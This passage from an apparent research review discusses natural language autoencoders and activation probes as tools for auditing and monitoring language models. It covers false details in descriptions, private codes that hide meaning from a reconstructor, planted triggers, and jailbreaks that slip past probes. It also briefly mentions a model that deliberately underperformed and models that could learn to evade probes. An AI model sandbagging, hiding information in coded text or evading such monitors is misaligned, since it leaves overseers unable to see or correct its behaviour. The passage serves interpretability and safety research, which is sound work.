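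Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide more evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or the native language of a student writing in English. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text. If the verbalizer had only restated the text, its descriptions should not have improved accuracy. However, the verbalizer may have learned to make some of these inferences in its own training.

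### Are the details true?

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the input text. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring tokens. They advise reading descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

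A good reconstruction doesn't show that the details are right, as Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, demonstrated with a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The audit changed one claim c in a description z to a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction score r fell:

Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

If Δ is close to zero, the reconstruction doesn't depend on that claim. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected its score, while hiding the content words ruined it, so the score evidently reflects the gist of the text.

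Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, when the activation did contain a topic, the reconstruction score detected it only 28% of the time. If the audit missed real details at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%, which is still low. Specific facts were also hard to find with a probe, so the verbalizer probably produced many details that the activation didn't contain.

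Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial reply. They found that deleting true claims from descriptions hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so training somewhat favors accurate descriptions. But the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

Worse, the verbalizer and the reconstructor may develop a private code, in which a false statement stands for something else. Dingeto found such codes in all five runs of ordinary NLA training on small artificial examples. A separately trained reconstructor, given the descriptions, made little use of the coded statements but still used the true ones.

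Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in Claude's NLAs. Reconstruction remained nearly as good after they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. This rules out codes that depend on exact wording. A code in which, say, "king" stands for "merchant" could survive translation, so Dingeto's test with a separate reconstructor would also be useful.

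Dingeto's solution is to train the target model so that a simple probe can read chosen information from its activations. In a small language model trained this way, a probe detected false descriptions written to score well on reconstruction, with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without this training. The developer has to choose the information before training, so the method can't reveal an unexpected secret.

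### Present in the activation, or used by the model?

Even a true description shows only that information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and turned the change into an intervention. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two results and added it to the activation:

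h′ = h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally rhymed with "rabbit". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Changing it to a mouse, along with related words, made the model end the second line with "mouse" or "house" instead, though this worked only about half the time and some of the lines came out garbled.

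Steering toward "mouse" might simply make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, even though the edit didn't mention any number the model could output. The behavior itself was fragile and didn't appear in the public version of the service.

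### What verbalizers miss

A verbalizer can also omit information that is in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a planted trigger may be unable to describe it, even when other tools can detect it. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of such a model might also be unable to describe the trigger.

How well an NLA works also depends on which layer it is given. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests on Qwen3-8B, the NLA trained to read layer 24 found the secret words of six Taboo models more reliably when given an earlier layer. Bazzani and Mossing then trained NLAs that receive layers 8 to 35 together. These NLAs made the six words easier to find and did about as well or better on the other tests.

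Another weakness of oracles is that the question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a model that had deliberately underperformed on a question about electronic locks. An NLA receives no question, so its mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's answer to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

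### More training helps some tests and hurts others

NLA training optimizes reconstruction, which may not be what an auditor needs. Bazzani and Mossing followed twelve training runs, covering four versions of the method, for 500 steps each. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps, but then the results diverged:

| What the NLA has to reveal | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A Taboo model's secret word | Kept improving for most of training |
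| A concept the researchers inserted into the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| The technique the model used to solve a math problem without written reasoning | Got worse |
| The historical period of a book | Got worse |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Little change |
| A blogger's age group | Little change |

The reconstruction kept improving while the scores on math and historical period fell. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaces information useful to an auditor with information that helps more with reconstruction, such as quotations from the text. Training an NLA for as long as its loss keeps falling could therefore produce a worse auditing tool.

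The result for misleading hints may have a different cause. The NLA has to reveal what the model would have done without the hint, and activations may contain little information about that. Bazzani and Mossing cite another 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behavior. When auditors ask why a model did something, they often want to know whether a different prompt would have changed what it did.

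False statements were easier to reduce. For the final 50 training steps, the researchers used another model to reward verifiably true claims and penalize false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate and the NLA less sensitive to inserted concepts. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to prove false.

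### Monitors in use

Auditors can study a few suspicious transcripts in detail, but a monitor has to process all of a model's traffic, and NLAs are too slow for that. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens of output.

Averaging the activations of neighboring tokens reduces the computation needed, but its effect on detection depends on how the information is spread across tokens. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made Taboo words harder to detect, because they show up mainly at the start of the model's turn. It made invented facts easier to detect, provided the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage.

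Probes take far less computation, and companies already use them. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of research papers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run activation probes to catch misuse. Anthropic's probes screen requests and answers for content about chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's probes screen only the user's input, for cyberattacks. Known jailbreaks still got past every method Google DeepMind tested more than 1% of the time. Detecting dangerous requests is also a different task from finding a model's hidden motives, and neither company's work dealt with models that learn in training to evade a probe.

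Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic now wants monitors for the second task as well. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's output may therefore reveal less and less about how it reached a decision. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.
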